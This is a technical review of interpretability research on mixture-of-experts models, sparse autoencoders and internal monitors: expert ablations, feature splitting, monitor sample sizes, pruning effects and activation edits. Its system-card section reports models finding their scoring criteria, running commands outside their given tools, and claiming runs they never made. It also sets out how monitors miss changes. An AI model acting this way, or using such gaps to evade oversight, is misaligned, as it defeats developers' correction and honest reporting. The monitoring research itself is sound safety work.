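Language models tend to direct much of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, which carry little content and absorb attention not needed elsewhere. Extremely large values in these tokens' vectors make this possible, and in MoE models a handful of "super experts" produce those values. Aleksandrov and colleagues identified three in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one in each of three early layers. They receive between 0.1 and 1.3 times as many tokens as the average expert. This is enough for them to have their effect, because their largest outputs come at the very start of a text.

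With just these three of Qwen's 6,144 experts removed, seven of the eight versions tested, including the original, gave no readable answers. The score of the other version, which had 100 prompt-tuned vectors, fell from about 0.83 to 0.41. Removing the two super experts in GPT-OSS-20B had a much smaller effect, and the largest drop was from 0.784 to 0.726. The model has a built-in way for attention to go to no token, which probably makes it less dependent on its super experts.

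Removing experts because they are rarely used is therefore risky. In the Qwen version with 200 prompt-tuned vectors, the less-used half of the experts handled only 11% of the routing, but removing them left the model with no readable answers. Removing the same number of experts but sparing the super experts gave a score of 0.803, close to the intact model's 0.816. Usage alone also didn't predict which versions would fail, because the same procedure removed the same two super experts from the original model, which still gave readable answers.

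Extreme outputs are not a reliable sign that an expert is important to a model's behavior. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing super experts, which have extreme outputs, from Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 makes the models repeat themselves on math problems. Some experts in the final layers also have extreme outputs, but removing those doesn't cause this repetition.

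Adaptations with the same score can differ in how much they depend on super experts. One prefix, trained at a higher learning rate, suppressed all three of Qwen's super experts, and removing them then lowered the score only from 0.807 to 0.803. Two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds kept all three active.

Removing super experts destroys Qwen's ability to label comments, but it also destroys most of its other abilities, so this doesn't show that they caused the improvement in labeling. To connect an expert to a particular behavior, researchers need to show that removing it damages that behavior more than others, as the experiments on French and Bengali did.

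### Do frequency and gate weight predict an expert's effect?

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested more broadly whether routing statistics predict the effect of removing an expert. They used OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They tested four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, the expert's mean gate weight when selected, and the average size and variability of the expert's output. The first two are the frequency and magnitude used throughout this report to separate recruitment from reweighting.

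For each statistic and layer, they sampled 200 token positions. At each position, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on the statistic, restored it, and then removed the one that ranked lowest. They compared how much each removal worsened the prediction of the next token. If the statistic reflects importance, removing the top-ranked expert should do more damage.

None of the 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic showed a reliable difference. An expert's gate weight on the token itself, rather than its average over the whole text, did predict the damage in one of 15 cases, the last layer of OLMoE. The effect there was small: if the differences were normally distributed, removing the expert with the higher gate weight would have done more damage at about 59% of positions, compared with 50% by chance.

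Redundancy probably explains much of this, because no statistic can do much to pick out the important experts in a layer when almost any of them is dispensable on a given token. In the early and middle layers tested in OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts typically lowered the probability of the correct next token by no more than 8%. In the last layer, the same removal lowered it by about 35%.

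The study doesn't establish that routing statistics and causal effects are unrelated. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that with 200 positions per test, they could miss modest effects. They also measured the damage only at the position where they removed the expert. A super expert acts mainly at the start of a text and affects later tokens through attention, so this test would probably have missed it.

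## Does the answer depend on how finely the model is divided?

An expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and a larger dictionary can replace one SAE feature with several narrower ones. The same change can therefore count as reweighting when the units are large and as recruitment when they are small.

### Two invented examples

Suppose the router selects an expert on the same tokens before and after fine-tuning, always with a gate weight of 0.25. The expert has three neurons, with these invented activations:

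| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weight of the expert | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neuron A | 4 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 4 |
| Neuron C | 2 | 3 |

Counting experts, nothing has happened. Counting neurons, B has switched on, A has fallen silent and C has become stronger.

The second example, also invented, uses two dictionaries for the same model. The small one has a single feature for health advice, while the large one has separate features for doses, side effects and seeing a doctor. Each narrow feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the broad feature's, so it adds 0.8 times its own activation to the broad feature. Before fine-tuning, a token activates only the dose feature, at 2, so the broad feature's activation is 1.6. After fine-tuning, the token also activates the other two narrow features, at 0.5 each, which raises the broad feature to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The same change therefore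 appears as one feature growing 50% stronger in the small dictionary and as two features switching on in the large one.

Suppose a large unit counts as active whenever any of its parts is active. Then at least one part must switch on whenever the large unit does, but a part can also switch on while the large unit is already active. Dividing a model more finely can therefore reclassify reweighting as recruitment, but not the reverse. Treating a whole layer as one unit rules out recruitment, because the layer always runs.

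This rule is exact only for nested units with a true zero. If a unit counts only above a threshold, several parts can each fall below it while the whole they form exceeds it. SAE dictionaries of different sizes also don't nest neatly.

### What steady routing can hide

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside experts during training. They gave neuron $i$ of expert $e$ an importance score on a set of texts:

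$$I_i^e = \lVert w_i^e\rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big[g_e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\big]^2}$$

Here $g_e(t)$ is the expert's gate weight on token $t$, or zero if the router doesn't select the expert, $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $w_i^e$ is the vector the neuron writes.

One study compared successive versions of two models, OLMoE and OpenMoE, saved during pre-training. Each comparison, or transition, covered one layer and one kind of text, such as code or medicine. The study selected transitions in which at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts and the rank correlation between old and new neuron importance was below 0.90. On fresh text, 209 of the 240 selected OLMoE transitions met both conditions again, as did 22 of 27 in OpenMoE.

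So neurons can reorganize while expert usage barely changes. Of the 240 selected cases, 209 replicated, but this rate doesn't measure how common such cases are, since the 240 were about 4% of OLMoE's 5,808 transitions. Across all 5,808 transitions, the median rank correlation was 0.94 for neurons and 0.99 for experts.

To measure how much of the change happened inside experts, Zhou and colleagues wrote each neuron's share of the layer's importance as $P = m\,q$, where $m$ is its expert's share and $q$ is its own share within the expert. The change then splits in the same way as frequency times magnitude:

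$$\Delta P = \bar q\,\Delta m + \bar m\,\Delta q$$

They added up the absolute size of each part over all neurons. The within-expert part's median share of the combined size was 0.78 in the selected OLMoE transitions and 0.65 in OpenMoE.

The researchers measured these shares on the same text they used to select the transitions, and the selection favored stable experts and changing neurons. A third model family, Instella, provides a partial check because its transitions were not selected this way. Its median shares were 0.57 to 0.71 across five training stages. But the share can be high even when the changes are mostly noise, because random changes in neurons partly cancel when summed over an expert. In Instella's last two stages, the median share was 0.71, although the within-expert changes correlated at only 0.15 to 0.18 between two sets of text. The OLMoE changes are more convincing because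 changes in the neurons' shares of importance correlated at 0.58 between texts.

Like the usage profiles described earlier, the load measure does not detect when tokens exchange experts. An expert's neurons could therefore seem to reorganize simply because the expert was processing different tokens.

Even a real reorganization isn't necessarily recruitment. A neuron that contributes 3 on one token gets the same importance score as one that contributes 1 on each of nine tokens. Neurons in these models rarely have an activation of exactly zero, because each activation is the product of two continuously varying numbers, so researchers would have to choose a threshold below which a neuron counts as silent.

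The transitions above come from pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning still changed neuron rankings noticeably, especially in Instella, where the median correlation was 0.85 (0.91 for experts). In the later stages, including DPO, both medians exceeded 0.997. A correlation over a whole layer can miss a small group of neurons, so some recruitment could be hidden even though these values seem to leave little room for it. Moving 100 of the 65,536 neurons in an OLMoE layer from the bottom of the ranking to the top would leave the correlation at about 0.99. The sycophancy classifier described earlier selected at most 101 neurons in a whole model.

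### What one expert's selection can mean

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that an expert responds to a collection of narrow, mostly unrelated features. One expert in its results responds to C/C++ preprocessor directives and also to spices and herbs. If so, an expert's selection does not by itself show what kind of processing is under way, though it would if the expert had a single role.

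The method starts with an SAE and estimates how much removing each feature would affect the router's choice of an expert. For each of the most influential features, it collects passages where the feature is active, including some where the router selects the expert and some where it does not. A language model reads both groups and writes a description of when the expert runs.

A second language model tests each description by using it to judge whether the expert was selected in new passages. The expert was selected in 15% of them. The F1 score, which combines the share of selections the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, averaged 0.49 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.60 for OLMoE-1B-7B. Lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always answering yes would score 0.26, so the descriptions are informative but far from complete. In one set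 of GPT-OSS results, the model using the descriptions found 64% of the selections, and 47% of its positive predictions were correct.

Lasy and colleagues measured how varied an expert's roles are by assigning each of its 20 most predictive features to one of about 50 groups based on meaning. The 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE. They would all fall into one group if the expert handled a single domain, and into about 16.6 if they were assigned at random. Experts therefore have some coherence, but much less than labels such as "the medical expert" suggest.

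This result also depends on how finely the features are divided. With five groups, no expert could span more than five. A broad field such as medicine may span several of the 50 groups. The count also gives the twentieth feature the same weight as the first, even if it affects routing much less.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that the expert is a useful unit of analysis. They find that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in dense models, and that the difference grows as routing gets sparser. They describe experts as specialists in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

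The two accounts may partly describe different tokens. According to Lasy and colleagues, Herbst and colleagues tested their descriptions on passages where the expert's effect was largest, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Lasy and colleagues used ordinary selections, on which a version of the rival method scored 0.38 for GPT-OSS and 0.31 for OLMoE. An expert could have one clear role when its output is strong and a mixture of roles otherwise, just as one feature represented Python docstrings only at high activations.

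During a behavioral shift, an expert's frequency can therefore stay constant while the kinds of tokens it handles change. If it loses some tokens about spices and gains the same number about preprocessor directives, a count of experts would miss the change, but SAE features measured on the same tokens would show one role replacing the other.

### Similar states, similar experts

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* traces expert usage to the geometry of the model's internal vectors. Two vectors that are close in the directions the router responds to must get similar scores. Measurements on five models confirmed this and also showed that vectors far apart could get either similar or different scores.

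Different input vectors must sometimes produce the same router scores, because there are fewer scores than numbers in the vector. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router reduces a vector of 2,048 numbers to 128 scores, so the vector can change in at least 1,920 independent directions without altering any score. Such a change can affect what the selected experts compute, but not which experts that layer selects or their gate weights.

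Training can also make a router insensitive to parts of the vector. The paper derives, under simplifying assumptions, that a penalty for uneven expert use pushes the router toward insensitivity to the part that all tokens share. GPT-OSS-20B showed signs of this, while models trained without such a penalty did not. If fine-tuning mainly strengthened the shared part, routing might hardly change.

Expert usage can also vary for reasons unrelated to the task. When two models solved the same competition problem, their solutions had an expert overlap of about 0.6, no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems. A change in style could therefore look like a change in problem-solving.

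Expert use also depends on whether the model is reading or answering. GPT-OSS-20B used the same late-layer experts to read an exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon, but the usage diverged once it began to answer the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised prediction error by less than 10% on prompts but by much more on generated answers. This makes it more important to extend the earlier route-copying test, which covered only the user's message, to the answer.

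### Features that split and return

Larger dictionaries often divide broad features into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Anthropic researchers illustrated this in 2023 with a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, that feature split into separate ones for letters, digits and encoded text.

Sometimes a broad feature remains in a larger dictionary but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature responded to female words and names, including "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because that name had its own feature. With the larger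 dictionary, replacing "Sue" with "Lily" in a story could make it look as if the model had stopped representing the character as female.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features. When they inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had missed information. But the features of larger dictionaries were not basic. A second SAE, trained on the feature directions, broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

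Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the feature directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. The larger SAEs kept a similar number of broad features and added a long tail of narrow ones, instead of making every feature narrower.

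Some broad features, such as one for text beginning with "a", disappeared in mid-sized dictionaries and returned in larger ones. The table shows, for each two-letter beginning, the share of examples on which the best matching feature was active.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

So on many of the same examples, the feature is on in the smallest dictionary, off in the middle one and on again in the largest, even though the model hasn't changed. Peng and colleagues explain this with the concepts of pets, dogs and cats. A dictionary with room for only one of the three learns a general pet feature. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature covers all pets. With room for three, it can represent pets, dogs and cats separately.

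A limit on the number of active features can have the same effect, because a single "pet and dog" feature can replace separate "pet" and "dog" features. The larger dictionaries in the experiment also allowed more active features per text. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same allowance, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore reflect an overly strict limit more than the model's own concepts.

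That doesn't settle whether basic features exist. The mathematical argument for a unique set assumes that a sparse set of directions generates the model's vectors, which is the point in dispute. The matching rule was fairly loose, since it accepted a cosine similarity of 0.7, at which one direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. The experiments also didn't cover the internal vectors of models that generate text.

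Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs make it easier to compare levels of detail. Their features form nested groups, and each group must reconstruct the model's vector on its own. The features in the smallest groups therefore have to stay broad, which reduces splitting and gaps. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that features in these dictionaries can still be redundant or combine several concepts. Even so, if a broad feature strengthens while narrow ones switch on, a researcher can see both in one dictionary.

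### Choosing a level by its effects

One reason to treat experts as a privileged unit is that the model itself switches them on and off, but they may not be the units that control a behavior. An expert with several roles can be too coarse a unit, while a narrow feature can be too fine to have much effect on its own.

It is more useful to divide the model at the level where an intervention changes the behavior and little else. Blocking late-layer experts for French in Qwen3-30B-A3B meets this standard fairly well, since the model stopped answering in French but still solved the problems. Groups of experts therefore seem to be a sensible unit for studying the language of an answer.

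For code and mathematics, Zhou and colleagues intervened on neurons instead. After they removed the 10% of neurons most important for code, all six models solved at most 0.4% of the problems in two programming tests. Removing the neurons most important for mathematics cut scores on school mathematics to about 1% or less. Removing a random 10% never lowered any test score by more than 16 points.

The ranking finds neurons that the models need, but these may not be specific to code or mathematics. The researchers tested each damaged model only on matching tasks, and the neurons they removed included some that are also used in other domains. Some of these may belong to super experts, whose removal can break a model completely. But such removals don't always cause a general breakdown. Removing the neurons most important for general chat text from two newer Qwen models lowered scores on two common-sense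 tests by at most 5.7 points. Removing a model's code neurons and then testing it on French or medicine would show how specific the damage is.

Removing smaller units doesn't always preserve a model's abilities better than removing larger ones. Zhou and colleagues compared methods that remove individual neurons against REAP, an existing method that removes whole experts. Removing a quarter of GLM-4.7-Flash's neurons or experts lowered the average score from 74.7 to 71.9 with the better neuron method and to 69.0 with REAP. Removing half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's lowered it from 78.5 to 52.7 with the better neuron method and to 60.8 with REAP. The methods also ranked their units using different texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unit size.

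A fair test would intervene at several levels of division, remove about the same amount of computation at each, and measure the damage to the target behavior and to unrelated abilities. Researchers should choose the level on one set of examples and check it on another, since trying many divisions will make one look good by chance. They should also test removing groups of units, because other units may compensate when only one is removed. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that SAEs could split an on/off feature into many small ones without a clear meaning. Removing one of these might do almost nothing.

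What counts as recruitment then depends on the chosen level. Suppose the 64 features that made up the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B control refusal only as a group. Chat training recruited that group only if all 64 features were inactive in the base model. If some were already active, switching on the others would count as reweighting the group.

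## What should a monitor measure?

A monitor is an automated check that records a measurement inside a model and raises an alarm when that measurement changes. Developers can use a monitor to compare new and old versions of a model on the same text, or to follow a single version as it handles new text. They must choose what to record in advance, and a measurement that detects one kind of internal change can miss another completely.

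### Matching the measurement to the change

An older dictionary has no entry for a component that training creates. The missing component may raise reconstruction error, but averaging over all tokens can hide the increase. Suppose the dictionary normally leaves 27% of the variance unexplained, and a new component makes up 10% of a vector's squared length on 0.1% of tokens. If the dictionary misses the component entirely, the error on those tokens rises to about 34%, but the average over all tokens rises by less than 0.01 percentage points. A monitor should therefore record the error separately for each kind of text and keep the worst-reconstructed tokens for inspection. If the leftover errors on those tokens share a direction, the dictionary is probably missing something specific.

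Refreshing the dictionary can then give the component its own entry. Continuing to train the old dictionary is better than starting again, because a dictionary trained from scratch divides the activations differently, so its measurements can't be compared directly with past ones. A new entry also has to pass the earlier tests for false new features.

An old component that becomes active in a new context already has an entry, so the monitor should track its firing frequency in each context. Its overall frequency can rise either because the model changed or because the mix of traffic did. Suppose a feature for fictional villains fires on 0.2% of tokens in creative writing, which makes up 20% of the traffic, and nowhere else. Its overall frequency is 0.04%. If an update makes it also fire on 1% of tokens in medical answers, which make up 2% of the traffic, the overall frequency rises to 0.06%.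 It would also rise to 0.06% if the model stayed the same and creative writing grew to 30% of the traffic.

Showing that a feature was silent takes much more text than observing it fire. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens in medical answers, about 160 tokens give an 80% chance of seeing it fire at least once. Showing with 95% confidence that it used to fire on fewer than 0.01% of tokens takes about 30,000 tokens on which it never fired.

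A component can grow stronger on tokens where it was already active without any change in how often it is active, so the monitor has to record magnitude. It should compare magnitudes on the same tokens before and after the shift, because newly active tokens can lower the mean, as in the earlier threshold example.

The monitor's designer also has to choose the magnitude that triggers an alarm. A low threshold would have given an early warning in GPT-4o, where the toxic persona feature rose with a smaller amount of bad training data than it took to produce misaligned answers. But it would also cause more false alarms elsewhere.

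Monitoring an MoE model doesn't require a dictionary, because the router already supplies the expert selections and gate weights. But a monitor that counts changed experts has to allow for the fact that rounding errors alone can swap some of them.

### How much text a monitor needs

Suppose developers compare two separate samples of text and accept a 5% risk of an alarm when nothing has changed, and a 20% risk of missing a real change. If tokens are independent, the standard formulas for each sample are

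$$n_{\text{tokens}} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}, \qquad n_{\text{firings}} = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the firing frequencies before and after, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the magnitude, and $\delta$ is the change in its mean.

Detecting a rise in a feature's firing frequency from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 tokens per sample. Detecting a 10% rise in its magnitude, when the standard deviation is half the mean, takes about 390 firings per sample. At a frequency of 0.1%, that means about 390,000 tokens, or 17 times as many.

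The change in frequency takes far fewer tokens to detect here because it is a doubling, while the change in magnitude is a rise of only 10%. Detecting a 10% rise in frequency, from 0.1% to 0.11%, would take about 1.65 million tokens per sample, four times as many as detecting a 10% rise in magnitude. Recruitment takes few tokens to detect when it is large, as it often will be for a feature that was almost never active before.

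Real tokens are not independent. A feature that fires once in a text is likely to fire again nearby, so ten firings in one story may be little more informative than one. If each text supplies $b$ observations with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required sample grows by a factor of about $1 + (b-1)\rho$. For texts of 500 tokens, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the requirement from 23,500 tokens to about 141,000. For magnitude, only firings count as observations. If each text where the feature is active contains five firings with a correlation of 0.5, the requirement triples to about 1.2 million tokens. These correlations are made-up examples, and developers would have to measure the real ones for each feature.

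Running both versions of a model on the same text reduces the number of tokens needed. If the feature still fires wherever it did before and also fires on another 0.1% of tokens, about 8,000 independent tokens are enough to detect the change, because six new firings and no lost ones would already be significant at the 5% level.

Tracking many features at once requires even more tokens. With 3 million features and a 5% false-alarm risk for each, about 150,000 would trigger an alarm even if nothing had changed. Limiting the risk of any false alarm across all of them to 5% would take roughly five times as many tokens per feature. Tracking a short list of features takes fewer tokens, but it can only catch changes in features that someone thought to include.

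### Features that stay silent on relevant text

These calculations assume that a feature fires whenever its concept is present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages on which the feature fired and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

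Most features had high sensitivity. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with about a million. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider across seven other SAE designs, and it was higher in dictionaries that allow more active features per token.

The exceptions matter more for monitoring. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Each feature was tested on only ten passages, so chance may explain some of the 82 low scores, but it is unlikely to explain the 23 lowest. The failures also don't occur because the passages were poor imitations of the features' real examples. People judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

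A feature with a clear label can therefore miss much of what the label describes. At a sensitivity of 0.5, a doubling in a concept's true frequency from 0.1% to 0.2% appears as a rise from 0.05% to 0.1%, and takes about 47,000 tokens to detect instead of 23,500. A larger sample can't fix the problem if the misses are systematic. For example, a feature for harmful requests that responds only to certain phrasings can switch on when users change their wording, which would look like recruitment.

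The rarest features may be worse. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 usable examples in 2 million tokens and features that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. In the million-feature SAEs, the two filters removed 79% of the features. Tian and colleagues suggest studying groups of features that together cover a concept. This would also suit a monitor, since one feature may fire where another fails to.

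### Recalibrating after compression

Developers often compress a model before releasing it, for example by pruning, which sets some of its weights to zero. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained SAEs on three small models before and after pruning and looked for features with closely matching directions. Rare features had a match far more often than frequent ones. After pruning removed the smallest 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth.

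The dictionaries themselves may be producing this pattern, which would otherwise be good news for monitoring rare but dangerous behavior. SAEs trained with different random seeds on the same model, pruned or unpruned, shared only 1–4% of their features by this measure. Matches between the unpruned and pruned models were far more common, probably because those SAEs used the same seed and so had the same starting values. Rare features get fewer training updates, so they may match mainly because they stayed close to those values. Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds on the unpruned and pruned models would test this.

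Borobia and colleagues also applied existing SAEs, unchanged, to the pruned models, which is closer to what a monitor would do. One pruning method removes the smallest weights, while the other, Wanda, also considers how large each weight's input usually is. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

| Model | Weights removed | Variance unexplained | Active features per token | Perplexity |
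|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 1.1% | 11.4 | 64 |
| | 50%, Wanda | 2.4% | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| | 50%, smallest | 7.7% | 4.5 | over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 26.7% | 89.4 | 410 |
| | 30%, Wanda | 28.3% | 93.1 | 489 |
| | 50%, Wanda | 37.3% | 111.9 | 904 |
| | 30%, smallest | 36.9% | 52.9 | 2,359 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing SAEs remain usable after Wanda pruning of up to 50%. But in the second row, the model could hardly predict text at all, even though the SAE still explained nearly 98% of the variance and had almost the same number of active features. Neither measurement would have shown that the model was broken, so a monitor also needs to check the model's behavior.

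In Gemma 2, the number of active features rose by a quarter after one kind of pruning and fell by 41% after another. A monitor that kept its old alarm thresholds would report many features switching on or off together. After compressing a model, developers should therefore remeasure how often and how strongly its features activate on ordinary text before interpreting a change in any one feature.

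### What Anthropic has tracked

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an internal audit of a model before its release. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, and checked that reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable on other snapshots. For each of several sets of prompts, they then ranked features by how much their average activation per token rose between an early snapshot and the final model.

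Features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activations rose most on tests designed to elicit misbehavior. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of the four test sets. On one of those two, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase. Feature activations hardly changed on ordinary documents, so a monitor should measure different contexts separately. The top-ten lists also contain features for colons in data files and word fragments, so people still had to pick out the features that seemed important.

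Like other per-token averages, this ranking can't distinguish recruitment from reweighting. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes the features as activating more frequently. Anthropic suggests that the model could perhaps already recognize tests early in post-training, and that this recognition then became more salient. The averages fit both accounts. Reporting how often each feature was active, and how strongly when it was, would have been a small addition and could have helped to separate them.

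Anthropic's investigation of Claude Opus 4.5 started from one suspicious conversation. An automated auditor had given the model fake search results about a crisis at Anthropic, and the model answered the user without mentioning them. Features for ignoring planted instructions and for "holding back one's true thoughts" were active. Anthropic then checked these features on a random sample of reinforcement learning transcripts and found the same combination in several of them. This is a sensible way to learn whether an odd case is isolated, although the system card gives only examples and doesn't report how often the combination occurred.

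The same card shows how a feature's label can cause false alarms. A feature for fraud and deception also fired when users asked the model to play a human character, including in a harmless exercise for call center staff. Anthropic could not rule out that the model represented the roleplay as deceptive. If a monitor detects such a feature in a new context, that is a reason to read the transcript, but it is not yet evidence of deception.

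By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, Anthropic was monitoring features at scale during reinforcement learning. It selected features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The system recorded each feature's highest activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those where, for instance, the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

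The system found real problems. A "strategic manipulation" feature became active while the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. In another case, features for bypassing security became active as the model found a way to run commands outside the tools it had been given. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but never used the features as a direct training signal.

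Recording a feature's maximum activation is useful for catching a single bad action in a long transcript. The maximum can rise when a silent feature switches on or an active one grows stronger, but it barely changes when a feature fires weakly on many more tokens. It also tends to rise with transcript length. If 1% of ordinary 1,000-token transcripts exceed the threshold, about 10% of ordinary 10,000-token transcripts will, assuming that their parts are independent. The calibration set therefore needs transcripts similar in length to those being monitored.

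False alarms also accumulate across features. If 100 independent features each have a 1% false-positive rate, 63% of ordinary transcripts will exceed at least one threshold. Even with one feature, if 0.1% of transcripts contain the bad behavior and the monitor catches 90% of them, only about 8% of its flags will be correct, so the later stages of review are essential.

A feature's role may change even if its activation doesn't. In the same investigation, Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, with no clear relationship between a feature's effect on behavior and how much its activation had shifted. A monitor for a particular behavior therefore needs occasional tests of whether its features still affect that behavior, as well as new alarm thresholds.

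### From features to written descriptions

More recent system cards use a different method. The main internal analysis in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations on a token into a written description. A Claude-based investigator compares these descriptions with what the model wrote. In one case, the model wrote that a new game strategy had won decisively "in my runs", while the descriptions indicated that it had never run anything.

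Written descriptions can capture a combination of concepts for which no SAE feature exists, but they provide no activation value. They also need checking because Anthropic warned in the Mythos Preview card that a similar technique could invent details.

Scores based on the descriptions reintroduce the threshold problem. As cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10 for several internal states, and Anthropic reports the share that scores 6 or higher. For evaluation awareness, that share was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, raising all of them by a fifth of a standard deviation would produce this difference. A small group of transcripts in which the model began to act on its awareness could also produce it. Publishing the whole distribution of scores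 would help distinguish these two explanations.

### SAE features or a simple probe?

If developers know which behavior they want to catch, they can train a linear probe on labeled examples. Probes often do better than SAE features. On the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent true features. The probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. If misses and false alarms are equally common, the probes miss about 3% of cases and the SAE misses about 12%.

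The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from labels and had a threshold tuned for each feature. Restricting the test to frequent features also gave each probe plenty of positive examples. Part of the gap therefore reflects the value of labels, which developers may not have for a behavior nobody has seen yet.

Comparisons on real models can also favor SAEs because the SAE classifier uses more of the text than the ordinary probe does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, discusses a 2025 study of Gemma-2-9B by Kantamneni and colleagues. SAE classifiers that pooled features over many tokens seemed to have an advantage, but it shrank when the ordinary probes could also combine information from many tokens. A probe that reads only the last token may miss a warning sign in the middle of a text, whether or not SAE features are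 better. According to the survey, pooling doesn't explain every disagreement between studies, which also differ in their models, features and classifiers.

A probe can also find information that no single feature isolates. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted which particle directions the model would reconstruct badly, ranking a bad case above a good one 92.5% of the time. No individual SAE feature passed the tests for this task, so the information was apparently spread over several features.

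A probe is less useful, however, for telling recruitment from reweighting. Its score is a weighted sum of the model's activations, so it can rise because one component has switched on, another has grown stronger, or something that used to lower the score has weakened. SAE features can help separate these cases once the probe has detected a shift, and they can also reveal changes that no probe was trained to detect.

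Anthropic's monitoring system for Mythos Preview would be a good place to compare features with probes. It used contrasting sets of examples to find the features it tracked, and the same examples could train probes. Running both on the same transcripts, with the same number of flags allowed, would show which finds more of the behavior that reviewers consider worrying.

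## Should an intervention change which components act or how strongly they act?

When a monitor finds an unwanted change, developers can try to reverse it without retraining by editing the model's activations or routing as it runs. Multiplicative edits can only strengthen or weaken components that are already active, while additive edits can switch on silent ones. In the experiments so far, how well an edit adapts to the input seems to matter at least as much as whether it adds or multiplies.

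### Four ways to edit a feature

Suppose an SAE feature has direction $d$ and activation $f$ on a token where the model's vector is $a$. The last two columns of the table show how much of the feature the vector contains after each edit, with $c = 1.5$, $\alpha = 2$ and $v = 3$.

| Edit | New vector | Silent before ($f$ = 0) | Active before ($f$ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | $a - f d$ | 0 | 0 |
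| Multiply | $a + (c-1) f d$ | 0 | 6 |
| Add | $a + \alpha d$ | 2 | 6 |
| Clamp | $a + (v-f)d$ | 3 | 3 |

Multiplying a feature's activation $f$ by $c$ changes the vector by $(c-1)fd$, where $d$ is the feature's direction. This change is zero whenever $f$ is zero, so multiplying can't recruit a silent feature, however large $c$ is. Removing a feature multiplies its activation by zero, so it has no effect on a silent feature either. Adding and clamping can both switch a silent feature on.

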